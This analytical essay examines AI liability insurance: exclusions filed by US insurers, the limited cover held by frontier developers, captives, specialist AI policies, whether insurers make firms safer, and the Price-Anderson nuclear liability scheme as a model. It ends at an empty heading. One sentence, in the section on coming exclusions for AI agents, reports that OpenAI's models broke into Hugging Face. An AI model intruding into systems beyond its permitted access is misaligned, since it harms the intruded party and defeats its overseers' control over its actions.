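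The Geneva Association has published a chart, adapted from the insurance broker Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. This count overstates the gap in coverage, which is how CSIS reads it, because a business needs only one policy that covers a given loss. Cyber insurance doesn't normally cover injuries, for example, but the chart marks injuries and property damage from defective AI as insurable under general and product liability policies. It also marks data breaches as insurable under cyber policies and discrimination as insurable under employment policies. The worrying cases are the risks that the chart marks as excluded under every kind of policy.

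### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO made available three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what coverage each one removes.

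| Exclusion | What it removes | A claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | A shopper mixes two cleaning products on a store chatbot's advice and is poisoned |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The chatbot falsely tells shoppers that a rival store sells stolen goods |
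| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work | A heater catches fire because the AI-written instructions were wrong |

An insurer that adds only CG 40 48 would still pay for the poisoned shopper's injuries. The number of insurers with an AI exclusion is therefore a poor measure of how much cover they have withdrawn.

W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has proposed a much broader exclusion. It would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist, and the cyclist's lawyer alleges that AI planned the route. The insurer could refuse the claim even if the driver had planned the route without AI. The lawyer would have good reason to leave out the allegation, since an uninsured delivery company may be unable to pay, but can't always tell in advance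 which allegation will matter.

Insurers usually need a state's permission before using new wording of this kind. The technology news site The Information reported on April 23, 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. More than 60 insurance groups have filed such requests, according to CSIS, and most of them use the ISO wording. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

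These figures show how many insurers have prepared to exclude AI, not how many have done so. An approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer puts it into a customer's policy, usually at renewal. A one-year policy that began in October 2026 without the exclusion will normally run without it until October 2027. AIG filed for an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers would probably go on to use the exclusions they had filed, but that nobody would know how widely until renewals came in.

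Some policies have now been renewed, and Lucas (2026) reported on November 13, in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. It is still hard to tell how far they have spread, because each state sees only its own filings and no institution had combined them nationally when CSIS wrote its paper.

Insurers can also set a lower limit for AI losses instead of excluding them. A policy with a $10 million limit might pay at most $250,000 if AI caused the loss. The customer still has some AI cover, but may not notice the lower limit until it makes a claim.

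The next exclusions will probably concern AI agents. Verisk confirmed on July 10, 2026, that it was drafting them. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

Frontier developers find it harder to buy enough insurance than most of their customers do. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which Aon had arranged. That figure is more than a year old and was disputed at the time. Even if it was right, it was small for a company that had raised $60 billion from investors, as Semafor noted. It is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thought a company could assemble by combining policies.

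Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity (the capital insurers are willing to risk on one kind of loss) for the companies that supply AI models. He said insurers cannot afford one mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. By contrast, a large manufacturer can buy several billion dollars of cover for its factories, because insurers have plenty of experience with fires and can spread the risk over many sites.

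Anthropic's copyright settlement gives some idea of what happens when a claim exceeds a company's insurance cover. Authors sued Anthropic for allegedly using pirated books to train its models, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A federal judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

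Accounts differ on who paid for the settlement. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was using some of its own funds, but that it was unclear how much. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's October prospectus disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for the settlement. Insurers may therefore have paid part of it, but probably not most. A policy the size of OpenAI's would have covered only a fifth, even if all of it had applied to copyright. It might not have applied at all, since directors and officers policies often exclude intellectual property disputes (Abrams, 2025).

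Anthropic could afford the settlement, but it has told investors that it may not be able to buy enough insurance for a catastrophe. In its prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, the company warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

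This statement is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over omissions. Anthropic did not estimate how likely such an incident is or say how much cover it had tried to buy. Still, the warning agrees with what Kalinich said as a broker. Aon would earn commission on any cover it could arrange, so it has little reason to understate what is available.

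Developers have also taken on some of their customers' risks. Their contracts usually cap what a customer can recover, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception for intellectual property claims and promise to cover customers' losses from them. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises of this general kind. If a court found that a popular model's output infringed copyright, thousands of customers could claim under the same promise at once. The ordinary caps still apply to injuries, defamation and discrimination, and the customer needs its own insurance for those.

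### Captives

A company that can't buy enough insurance can set money aside for future claims (self-insurance) or set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. OpenAI has considered both, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*, and CSIS reports that Anthropic has explored a captive. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

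Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive and pays it a premium each year, then loses a lawsuit and owes $400 million. The captive pays, but the developer owns it and no outsider shares the loss, so the group as a whole is $400 million poorer, just as it would have been without insurance.

When a developer insures itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns, no outsider has to judge the risk. An ordinary insurer may ask for test results or refuse to cover a model because its own shareholders lose money if it misjudges the risk. A captive's managers work for the company they insure. If they set the premium too low, that company pays less now and more later, effectively from the same funds. A law that required developers to hold $1 billion of insurance but allowed captives would make them set money aside without requiring anyone else to examine their models.

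A captive does keep the $500 million available for claims, whereas a developer without one might have spent the money on computer chips. A captive can also buy reinsurance. If a reinsurer agreed to pay losses between $100 million and $500 million, it would have $400 million at stake and a good reason to inspect the developer. That scrutiny would come from the reinsurer, not the captive, and the developer would again have to persuade an outside company to take the risk.

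### Policies written for AI

A few insurers and start-ups now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. The policies differ considerably in what triggers a payout.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a performance target for a particular AI system, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system misses it. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and now covers it this way. If a lender had cover against an error rate above 3% and the rate rose to 6%, the lender could claim without waiting for anyone to sue.

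Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, pays when a business is sued over its use of generative AI. Under this kind of policy, the lender could not claim for a high error rate alone, but it could claim if a rejected applicant sued. Testudo's cover is also "claims-made", which generally means that it applies to claims made during the policy period. The insurer's exposure therefore ends soon after the policy does, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But the lender must keep renewing to stay covered. If it drops the policy in 2027 and an applicant sues in 2028 over a decision made in 2026, the old policy will probably not pay.

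Armilla sells cover for AI systems that perform badly, state falsehoods or break regulations, with limits of up to $25 million. It designs the policies, and insurers at Lloyd's of London supply the capital. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover if the customer's AI agent passes its AIUC-1 tests. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Other insurers have added AI to products they already sold. In June 2026 CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines, so those policies now state cover that was previously only implied. AXA XL made a narrower change in October 2024, extending its cyber insurance to certain AI losses, including those from violations of the EU's AI Act and from attacks that corrupt a model's training data. The extension is available only to companies that develop or run their own generative models, which excludes a law firm that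 subscribes to ChatGPT, although such a firm may need the cover more. The restriction is understandable, since an insurer can examine a model much more easily when its customer controls it.

Coverage limits of $25 million to $50 million are enough for many everyday harms. Either limit would have covered Arup's loss, and Air Canada's loss was so small that it would hardly have been worth a claim. But Anthropic's settlement was 30 times the largest of these limits, and none of these products appears to be meant for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

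Even policies with limits of this size can add up to large losses for insurers. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses, though Rosanes notes that this is not a forecast. Such an event would exhaust 2,000 policies of $50 million each.

### Will the market fill the gap?

In its paper, CSIS warns that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited, and that in the worst case a lack of insurance could halt the AI revolution. Its main example is the 2012 sanctions, in which the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying insurance to the tankers carrying the oil.

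The comparison is weak in one important respect, because nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured tankers, while no comparable rule stops a company from using or developing AI without insurance. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously with cover for only a small part of what they might owe. Investors bought Anthropic's shares within weeks of reading that its insurance might be inadequate. CSIS is more convincing about small businesses, which cannot absorb a large claim and whose customers often require proof of insurance before signing a contract.

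CSIS also contrasts the United States with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies. A state-controlled insurer there has begun to cover claims that AI-generated content infringes copyright or harms someone's reputation. Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly rose about 44% in 2025, but that category is much broader than AI, so the increase is weak evidence of how easily a Chinese company can insure a chatbot.

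Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed independent verifiers for AI, paid for the paper's research, and one of the paper's four recommendations is that governments license such verifiers. The need for verifiers looks more urgent if insurers are abandoning AI than if they are gradually learning to cover it. CSIS discloses the funding, and the filings it describes are real.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that fears about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that policies that neither mention nor exclude AI already cover many AI claims, and that explicit AI cover, now tiny, will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with narrow policies and low limits, and it is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey recommend dealing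 with AI liability one category at a time, because a problem with insuring one kind of harm need not affect the others.

Developments so far mostly support them on everyday harms. Between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it completely, according to research by the broker Willis reported by Rosanes. Cyber insurance developed in much the same way, as exclusions from ordinary policies created demand for a separate product. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers expressly cover some of the resulting losses, exclude others and don't address the rest. These mixed results support the category-by-category approach better than a general warning that AI is becoming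 uninsurable.

CSIS accepts that the new products give Abraham and Sharkey's argument some support. Its main objection is that the market may develop too slowly. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and businesses are adopting AI much faster than that. A company that loses its silent cover at its next renewal can't wait 20 years for a replacement. The concern is reasonable, but specialist AI policies were on sale before the standard exclusions took effect, so the gap may be shorter this time.

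Cyber insurance is a much less reassuring precedent for catastrophes. After more than 25 years, cyber insurers still exclude or restrict many of the largest losses, and a single $20 billion disaster would exceed the $16.6 billion American cyber insurance business that Abraham and Sharkey cite. AI insurance could also succeed commercially and still leave frontier developers with little cover for the harms that worry Anthropic's lawyers.

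## Whether insurers make the firms they insure safer

Insurance can compensate victims whether or not it prevents accidents. Many of its advocates also expect it to make AI developers safer, which is harder to show because being insured gives a firm less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout asks whether, even after accounting for moral hazard, buying insurance brings a firm closer to the socially best level of care than liability, market pressure and self-interest would without it.

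If the imaginary firm can pay its debts, liability alone leads it to take the $1 million precaution, because doing so cuts its expected damages from $2 million to $0.8 million a year. Insurance can at best preserve that incentive, which requires a perfectly risk-rated premium, while a flat premium removes it.

Insurance can make a firm safer than liability alone would only if the firm was taking too little care beforehand. The firm might be judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the full damages, or its managers might be overconfident. If they think an accident is ten times less likely than it is, a precaution that saves $1.2 million in expected damages seems to save only $0.12 million, and they skip it. An insurer that knew the true odds would cut the premium by $1.2 million for the precaution, which would persuade them to take it. But the same managers would think a $2 million premium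 ten times too high, so they would probably buy cover only if the law required it.

### The tools insurers have

Insurers can influence a customer's behaviour in several ways. Most of the examples below come from the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, and the two about petrol stations come from *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011).

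| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The customer pays the first part of each loss | A petrol station pays the first $5,000 of cleaning up a fuel leak |
| Risk-rated premium | Safer customers pay less | Car insurers often take 20% off for a hidden transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car |
| Inspection and advice | Experts look for dangers and suggest remedies | Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built |
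| Conditions of cover | The customer must follow the insurer's rules | Environmental insurers control which contractors may clean up a spill |
| Safety research | Insurers pay for knowledge that reduces claims | American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars withstand crashes |
| Refusal to insure | The insurer turns the customer away | In 1997 one insurer would not cover a station with bare steel tanks from 1975 |

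A retention preserves some of the incentive to take care that cover would otherwise remove, and a risk-rated premium can restore the rest. Insurers' other tools can make a solvent firm safer than it would have been uninsured, because they give it knowledge or compel it to act. The bluntest of these tools is refusing cover. CSIS says American insurers currently regulate AI "by withdrawal", meaning that they exclude its risks when they could be setting standards for it.

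### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for relying on these tools. They argue that insurers often know more than governments do. A court sees one accident at a time, and only the evidence the parties present. An agency may inspect only a small sample of an industry. An insurer sees thousands of claims and loses its own money when it misjudges them. If it finds a cheap precaution that prevents expensive accidents, it can require the precaution, lower its premiums and take customers from its rivals.

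Insurers can also pay for precautions that benefit people other than the buyer. A hidden transmitter deters thieves from stealing cars in general, since they can't tell which cars have one. The owner who buys it gets only a little of that benefit, so too few owners buy one. An insurer that covers many of the cars nearby gets more of it and can afford to offer a discount to owners who install one. This works much better for an insurer with half the market than for one with a twentieth.

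Ben-Shahar and Logue's strongest example is workers' compensation, which requires American employers to insure against injuries to their staff. They cite evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied premiums to each employer's record, especially at large firms. But workers' compensation also made employers liable regardless of fault, so its overall record can't show how much of the improvement came from insurance.

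In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the much older example of Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. Franklin also organised a volunteer fire brigade there, so any improvement in fire safety can't be credited to insurance alone. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, the AI insurer that employs Trout.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, named this view the "regulation thesis" and reject most of it. They accept that insurers try to reduce moral hazard, the carelessness that cover creates. But if a retention, the part of a loss that the customer pays, undoes only half of that carelessness, customers are still less careful than they were before they bought cover. Trout adds critics' usual examples: insurers underprice risks to win market share, fail to cooperate with each other, and help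 customers comply only on paper or hide information.

Insurers may not want risk to fall very far. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers have fewer accidents, but that insurers as a group depend on risk to stay in business. If a quarter of every premium goes to expenses and profit, an industry that halved its customers' losses would eventually halve the money it has for expenses and profit too. Competition limits this motive's effect, because one insurer can't keep firms from adopting a precaution that its rivals are willing to reward.

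Evidence from home insurance supports the sceptics. Schwarcz (2026) reports in *Collective Coverage* that in August 2023 only 14 of 102 home insurers in California gave discounts to owners who protected their own property against wildfire, and only 15 rewarded community-wide measures. Yet several studies estimate that community measures such as thinning forests could cut insurers' losses by 40% to 60% in many regions. California's rules require insurers to offer discounts for such work, but independent assessments have found the discounts too small to change what owners do.

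Schwarcz gives three main reasons. Policies last a year, so insurers ignore dangers that grow over decades. Many of the best precautions protect a whole neighbourhood, while insurers deal with one owner at a time. And owners often don't understand their policies or can't afford the work. The first two reasons also apply to frontier AI developers, since AI policies last about a year and much safety research would help every developer. The third hardly applies, because a frontier developer has brokers, lawyers and plenty of money.

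### Leaking fuel tanks

The best evidence that insurers make firms safer comes from petrol stations. In 1988 the US government began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that insured every owner, typically for about $100 per tank, however old or rusty the tank was. The funds in Michigan and Illinois ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

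Private insurers charged according to risk. In one insurer's price list, a new double-walled tank cost $185 a year to insure, and an old single-walled one cost $1,850. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, at an added cost of roughly $2,700. Under a flat fee, replacing them early would not have reduced what the station paid for coverage.

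Yin and colleagues compared the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| Leaks per 100 facilities per year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal standards came into force. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did, or about 400 fewer leaks a year. At $125,000 per leak, Michigan avoided about $400 million in cleanup costs over eight years. About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open, and half from the closure of stations especially likely to leak. Michigan did not have more closures overall, so a general decline in its fuel business can't explain the result.

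The estimated effect depends on how the two states are compared. Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 facilities. By that comparison, the switch prevented about 245 leaks a year rather than 400. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers of such sites normally test the soil, but they can't rule it out.

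More importantly, Michigan's stations had insurance both before and after 1995. The study is therefore good evidence that risk-rated cover leads to fewer accidents than flat-rate cover. It does not show that insured firms are safer than uninsured firms that victims can sue, the claim that Abraham and Schwarcz dispute.

Other work comes closer to that comparison, but only for firms that can't pay. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) find that insurance can lead owners of fuel tanks to take the right amount of care even where fines fail because small firms escape them by going bankrupt. Trout also cites a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling by Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve environmental outcomes. Both studies support compulsory cover more strongly for a small AI start-up than for Google.

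Fuel tanks are also unusually easy to insure. An insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form, engineers know that old steel corrodes, and thousands of leaks have shown which tanks are dangerous. Nobody can yet use a frontier model's age and developer to estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe.

### What cyber insurers did

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because software changes quickly and outsiders find it hard to judge how secure a company is. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) treat cyber insurance's record as a warning. They wrote shortly after California passed a frontier AI law that requires companies to report risks and safeguards. Unlike a bill vetoed a year earlier, the law does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

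They complain that cyber insurers competed on price. An insurer that insists on a three-week security audit will lose customers to one that asks for a two-page form, even if the audit would prevent more losses than it cost. Insurers therefore relied on shallow questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that its staff need a second proof of identity to log in, even though a forgotten administrator account still needs only a password.

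Insurers also reimbursed ransoms. When criminals lock a hospital's computers, paying them may be cheaper than rebuilding the system, so both the hospital and its insurer may want to pay. But each payment makes the next attack more attractive. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) is named for this kind of problem, in which cover changes the behaviour of people outside the contract. A retention gives the hospital a reason to improve its security but does not discourage the criminals. Liability cover for AI developers could have a similar but milder effect, since plaintiffs have more reason to sue a company whose insurer can pay.

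Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive. It credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s with helping to make two-factor authentication standard. The two accounts are compatible, because insurers can spread a cheap, existing precaution that they can ask about on a form, but the record gives little reason to expect them to find new precautions or check difficult ones. Trout, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff for the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether AI insurers will spread good practice or merely help their customers escape liability.

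### Where insurance could help

In a longer article from December 2025, Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. Trout first looks for distortions, meaning anything that makes firms take too much or too little care, since insurers can't improve on incentives that are already right. Trout then asks whether insurers are able and willing to correct those distortions.

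Competition among insurers can weaken their incentive to fund safety research. Suppose a $100 million research project would prevent $300 million of expected damages, shared equally among five equal developers. If rivals can copy the results, each developer would save only $60 million by paying for the project, so none would fund it. A single insurer that covered all five would save $300 million, so it would pay for the research. Five insurers that each covered one developer would have the same problem as the developers.

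A race for customers is harder to correct. Trout points out that even a perfectly fair premium leaves a developer with the same choice between safety and speed as before. An insurer can change the outcome only by doing more, such as setting minimum standards or refusing cover. It has an advantage in doing so because it has no stake in which of its customers wins the race. Trout expects this to produce a minimum level of safety rather than the ideal level.

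Overconfidence is most damaging when accidents are rare, because experience doesn't correct it. In studies, people tend to buy too little insurance against unlikely disasters, and managers of firms show similar biases. Insurers have more reason to think about such events. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, counting every risk they could reasonably foresee. But an underwriter whose pay depends on this year's sales may neglect claims that a successor will have to handle in the next decade.

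Trout also expects a serious AI accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did for nuclear power. Each developer has too little reason to prevent such an accident, because its rivals would bear much of the reputational damage. An ordinary liability insurer does not fully solve this problem, because it pays the victims' damages but not the developers' lost sales. It loses from the industry's damaged reputation only if its own business shrinks.

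Because of these distortions, Trout expects insurance to do more to reduce catastrophes that harm outsiders than everyday harm to customers. The article does not measure either effect. Trout's employer, AIUC, did not pay for the research but would benefit if lawmakers believed that insurance makes AI safer. However, AIUC mainly insures businesses' AI agents, where Trout sees less for insurers to improve, so the conclusion helps the company less than it might have.

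### Why Trout prefers a mutual

Trout thinks the best insurer for frontier AI would be a specialist that has no competitors and covers a few major developers against catastrophes only. Ideally, it would be a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders.

Each feature addresses one of the earlier failures. A specialist can afford staff who understand the technology. Without competitors, it would get the full benefit of its research and could demand an audit without losing the customer to a laxer insurer. But an ordinary monopoly could overcharge, and would have little reason to reduce the risk that creates demand for its insurance. A mutual's profits belong to the firms that pay its premiums, so it gains nothing by overcharging them or keeping their risk high.

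The evidence that such insurers make their members safer is thin. Franklin's company was a mutual, but there was no similar city without one to compare Philadelphia with. The usual modern precedent for a specialist is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers the country's reactors. The car insurers that back the industry's crash-testing institute represent about 80% of the market, which gives some support to the argument about market share, but Trout calls such cooperation the exception. Schwarcz, although a sceptic, reaches a related conclusion about home insurance, that a local government should be able to negotiate cover for all its residents so that the insurer has a reason to reward measures that protect everyone. The laws of most states make this unworkable, so it remains a proposal.

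### How negligence can keep standards low

A dominant insurer may have a reason to hold back safety improvements if its customers are liable only for negligence. Courts often treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of reasonable care, and an insurer that covers the whole industry can influence that practice.

Suppose ten developers identical to the imaginary firm have the same insurer. None takes the $1 million precaution, and courts accept this as normal. The insurer then persuades eight of them to take it, and courts begin to treat the other two as negligent.

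| Developers that take the precaution | Expected harm per year | Expected claims under negligence | Expected claims under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.0 million | $0 | $20.0 million |
| Eight | $10.4 million | $4.0 million | $10.4 million |
| All ten | $8.0 million | $0 | $8.0 million |

Under negligence, the insurer's campaign nearly halves the harm but raises its claims from zero to $4 million. Even if it persuades all ten developers, its claims only return to zero, and it has paid for the campaign. Under strict liability, each developer that takes the precaution saves the insurer $1.2 million a year. Courts are less predictable in practice, so an insurer would face some claims under either rule. But under negligence it has little reason to reward care beyond what the law requires, and some reason to keep the legal standard from rising.

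Under a negligence rule, insurers also benefit from helping customers look careful. Trout therefore concludes that regulation by insurance works best with no-fault liability, and if possible with liability that falls on the developer alone. This weakens the idea that a legislature could make developers safer by requiring insurance without changing the liability standard.

### Would it work for frontier AI?

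Trout finds nearly all of these distortions among frontier developers, which are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. Competition pushes them to fix common faults that customers notice, such as false answers, but preventing a very rare disaster wins few customers. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research given higher priority.

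This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The survey measured opinions rather than spending, and all the evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, which is old for an industry that changes this quickly. Still, the evidence fits the theory, and few people argue that developers spend too much on preventing catastrophes.

The second step, from saying that insurers might fix the problem to saying that they would, is weaker. The discounts they could offer may be too small to change how developers behave. If $20 billion of cover cost 2% a year, like the upper layer in the earlier example, the premium would be $400 million. A 25% discount for excellent safety would be worth $100 million, about 2% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024. Trout suspects that even having to keep $20 billion in cash would not change how the leaders of these companies behave. If so, a $100 million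 discount is unlikely to.

Most of the effect would therefore have to come from inspection, minimum standards and the threat of refusing cover. If the law required cover and only one insurer sold it, its refusal would shut a developer down. The insurer would in effect be a licensing agency, and it would need to know which safeguards work. It would have to learn this from tests and near misses, whereas insurers of fuel tanks learned from thousands of leaks.

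A mutual would also belong to the companies it inspected. It would still be better than a captive, because each developer's rivals would have their own money at stake and so a reason to object to its recklessness. But if all the developers are overconfident, as Trout suspects, sharing an insurer would not correct the error. They might also agree that none of them should have to slow down. Independent directors, or reinsurers with money at risk, could help, though Trout's argument for a mutual depends partly on its members being in charge.

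Trout limits the scheme to accidents, because nobody can insure against the consequences of their own deliberate attack. Premiums will not deter a terrorist from using a model to make a pathogen. The developer could still insure its own liability for carelessly releasing the model, but only if courts would hold it responsible for the terrorist's attack.

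## Nuclear power: capped liability, compulsory cover and shared losses

The American nuclear industry has worked for decades under rules close to the ones Trout wants for frontier AI. Operators are liable for the worst accidents without proof of fault and must buy insurance, and a single pool of insurers covers and inspects the country's power reactors.

### Why reactors were hard to insure

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to generate nuclear power, which only the government had handled until then. Power companies hesitated because one bad accident could bankrupt them. Insurers had no accident record to price from, very few reactors to spread the cost over, and a worst case larger than anything they had covered.

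Insurers responded by forming a pool, in which each company takes a fixed share of every policy. The pool first offered $60 million of cover, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. But a severe accident could cost far more than the pool's limit, and no insurer would offer more.

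The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry $60 million of insurance, committed the government to pay the next $500 million, and capped everyone's combined liability at the total of $560 million.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from reactor operators, who would each owe up to $5 million per reactor after a large accident anywhere in the country. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, so operators could owe up to $400 million. Private insurers offered another $160 million, which brought the total to $560 million and ended the government's obligation for large reactors. Congress later raised the maximum payment to $63 million per reactor and then to $95.8 million, and regulators now adjust it for inflation every five years.

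### Today's layers

The current figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, under a policy for the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Operators of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
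| Surcharge | The same operators, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress must consider further compensation | No fixed sum |

The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which all members of an industry owe only after one of them has a large accident. These premiums make up about 97% of the $15.5 billion in the first two layers. Private insurers provide the other 3%, and the amount they cover has not kept up with inflation. The original $60 million of private cover was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than insurers offer today.

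Suppose an accident at a single-reactor site does $6 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million. The operators of the 95 reactors pay the other $5.5 billion in equal shares of about $58 million per reactor. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the last of the money arrives in the third year. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for which claims to pay first.

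If the damage were $30 billion, the insurers would again pay $500 million, and the operators would pay their maximum of $165.9 million per reactor, including the surcharge. That would leave about $13.7 billion uncovered. The law commits Congress to consider what else to do for the victims but does not specify where the money would come from.

The operator whose reactor failed owes the same retrospective premium as an operator that did nothing wrong. In the $6 billion accident, its share is about 1% of the damage. Sharing the loss this widely makes victims much more likely to be paid, but it removes most of the financial incentive that liability would otherwise give each operator to prevent an accident.

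These rules apply to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. Smaller power reactors owe no retrospective premiums and need only $4.5 million to $74 million of insurance, based on the reactor's capacity and the number of people living nearby. The government pays above that, up to a total of $560 million. The threshold means that a larger plant can need less insurance than a smaller one. The Congressional Research Service describes a planned design with six 77-megawatt reactors, 462 megawatts in total, that would need at most $74 million of cover. A single 100-megawatt reactor would need $500 million.

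### No proof of fault, one payer and a cap

Price-Anderson applies a form of strict liability only to the most serious accidents. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a large radioactive release with severe consequences outside the plant, the operator and its insurers give up most of their usual defences. Victims have to show that the release caused their injury or damage, but not that anyone was careless. They have three years to sue after learning of the injury and its cause.

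Causation can still be hard to prove, because cancer may appear decades after exposure and doctors cannot yet reliably tell a tumour caused by radiation from one with another cause. Some recent claimants attribute their illnesses to exposures in the 1960s.

The Act also channels claims to one party, the operator. The operator's policy covers anyone else who may be legally responsible, such as the reactor's designer or a maintenance contractor, so a victim doesn't have to work out whom to sue. Insurers like this because it limits what they could lose. If every supplier bought its own cover, one accident could trigger dozens of policies, and insurers would offer less on each. For the same reason, ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers therefore know which policies expose them to nuclear losses. They can't know this for AI while most of their cover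 for it is silent, meaning that it is neither expressly included nor excluded.

Despite channelling, Japanese lenders fear that they could be liable for an accident at the American reactors they have agreed to finance, according to a Financial Times report reposted by nuclear-news as *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). US officials have told them they would not be liable, but have not put that assurance in writing.

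The liability cap equals the total of the layers of cover, so neither insurers nor operators can owe more than they have agreed to. When a cap covers only one kind of event, disputes arise over which events qualify. In *Cook v. Rockwell* (2015), a federal appeals court let people sue under state nuisance law over contamination too slight to count as a nuclear incident under the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers worry that such claims could be unlimited and uninsured.

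### How the insurers inspect and charge

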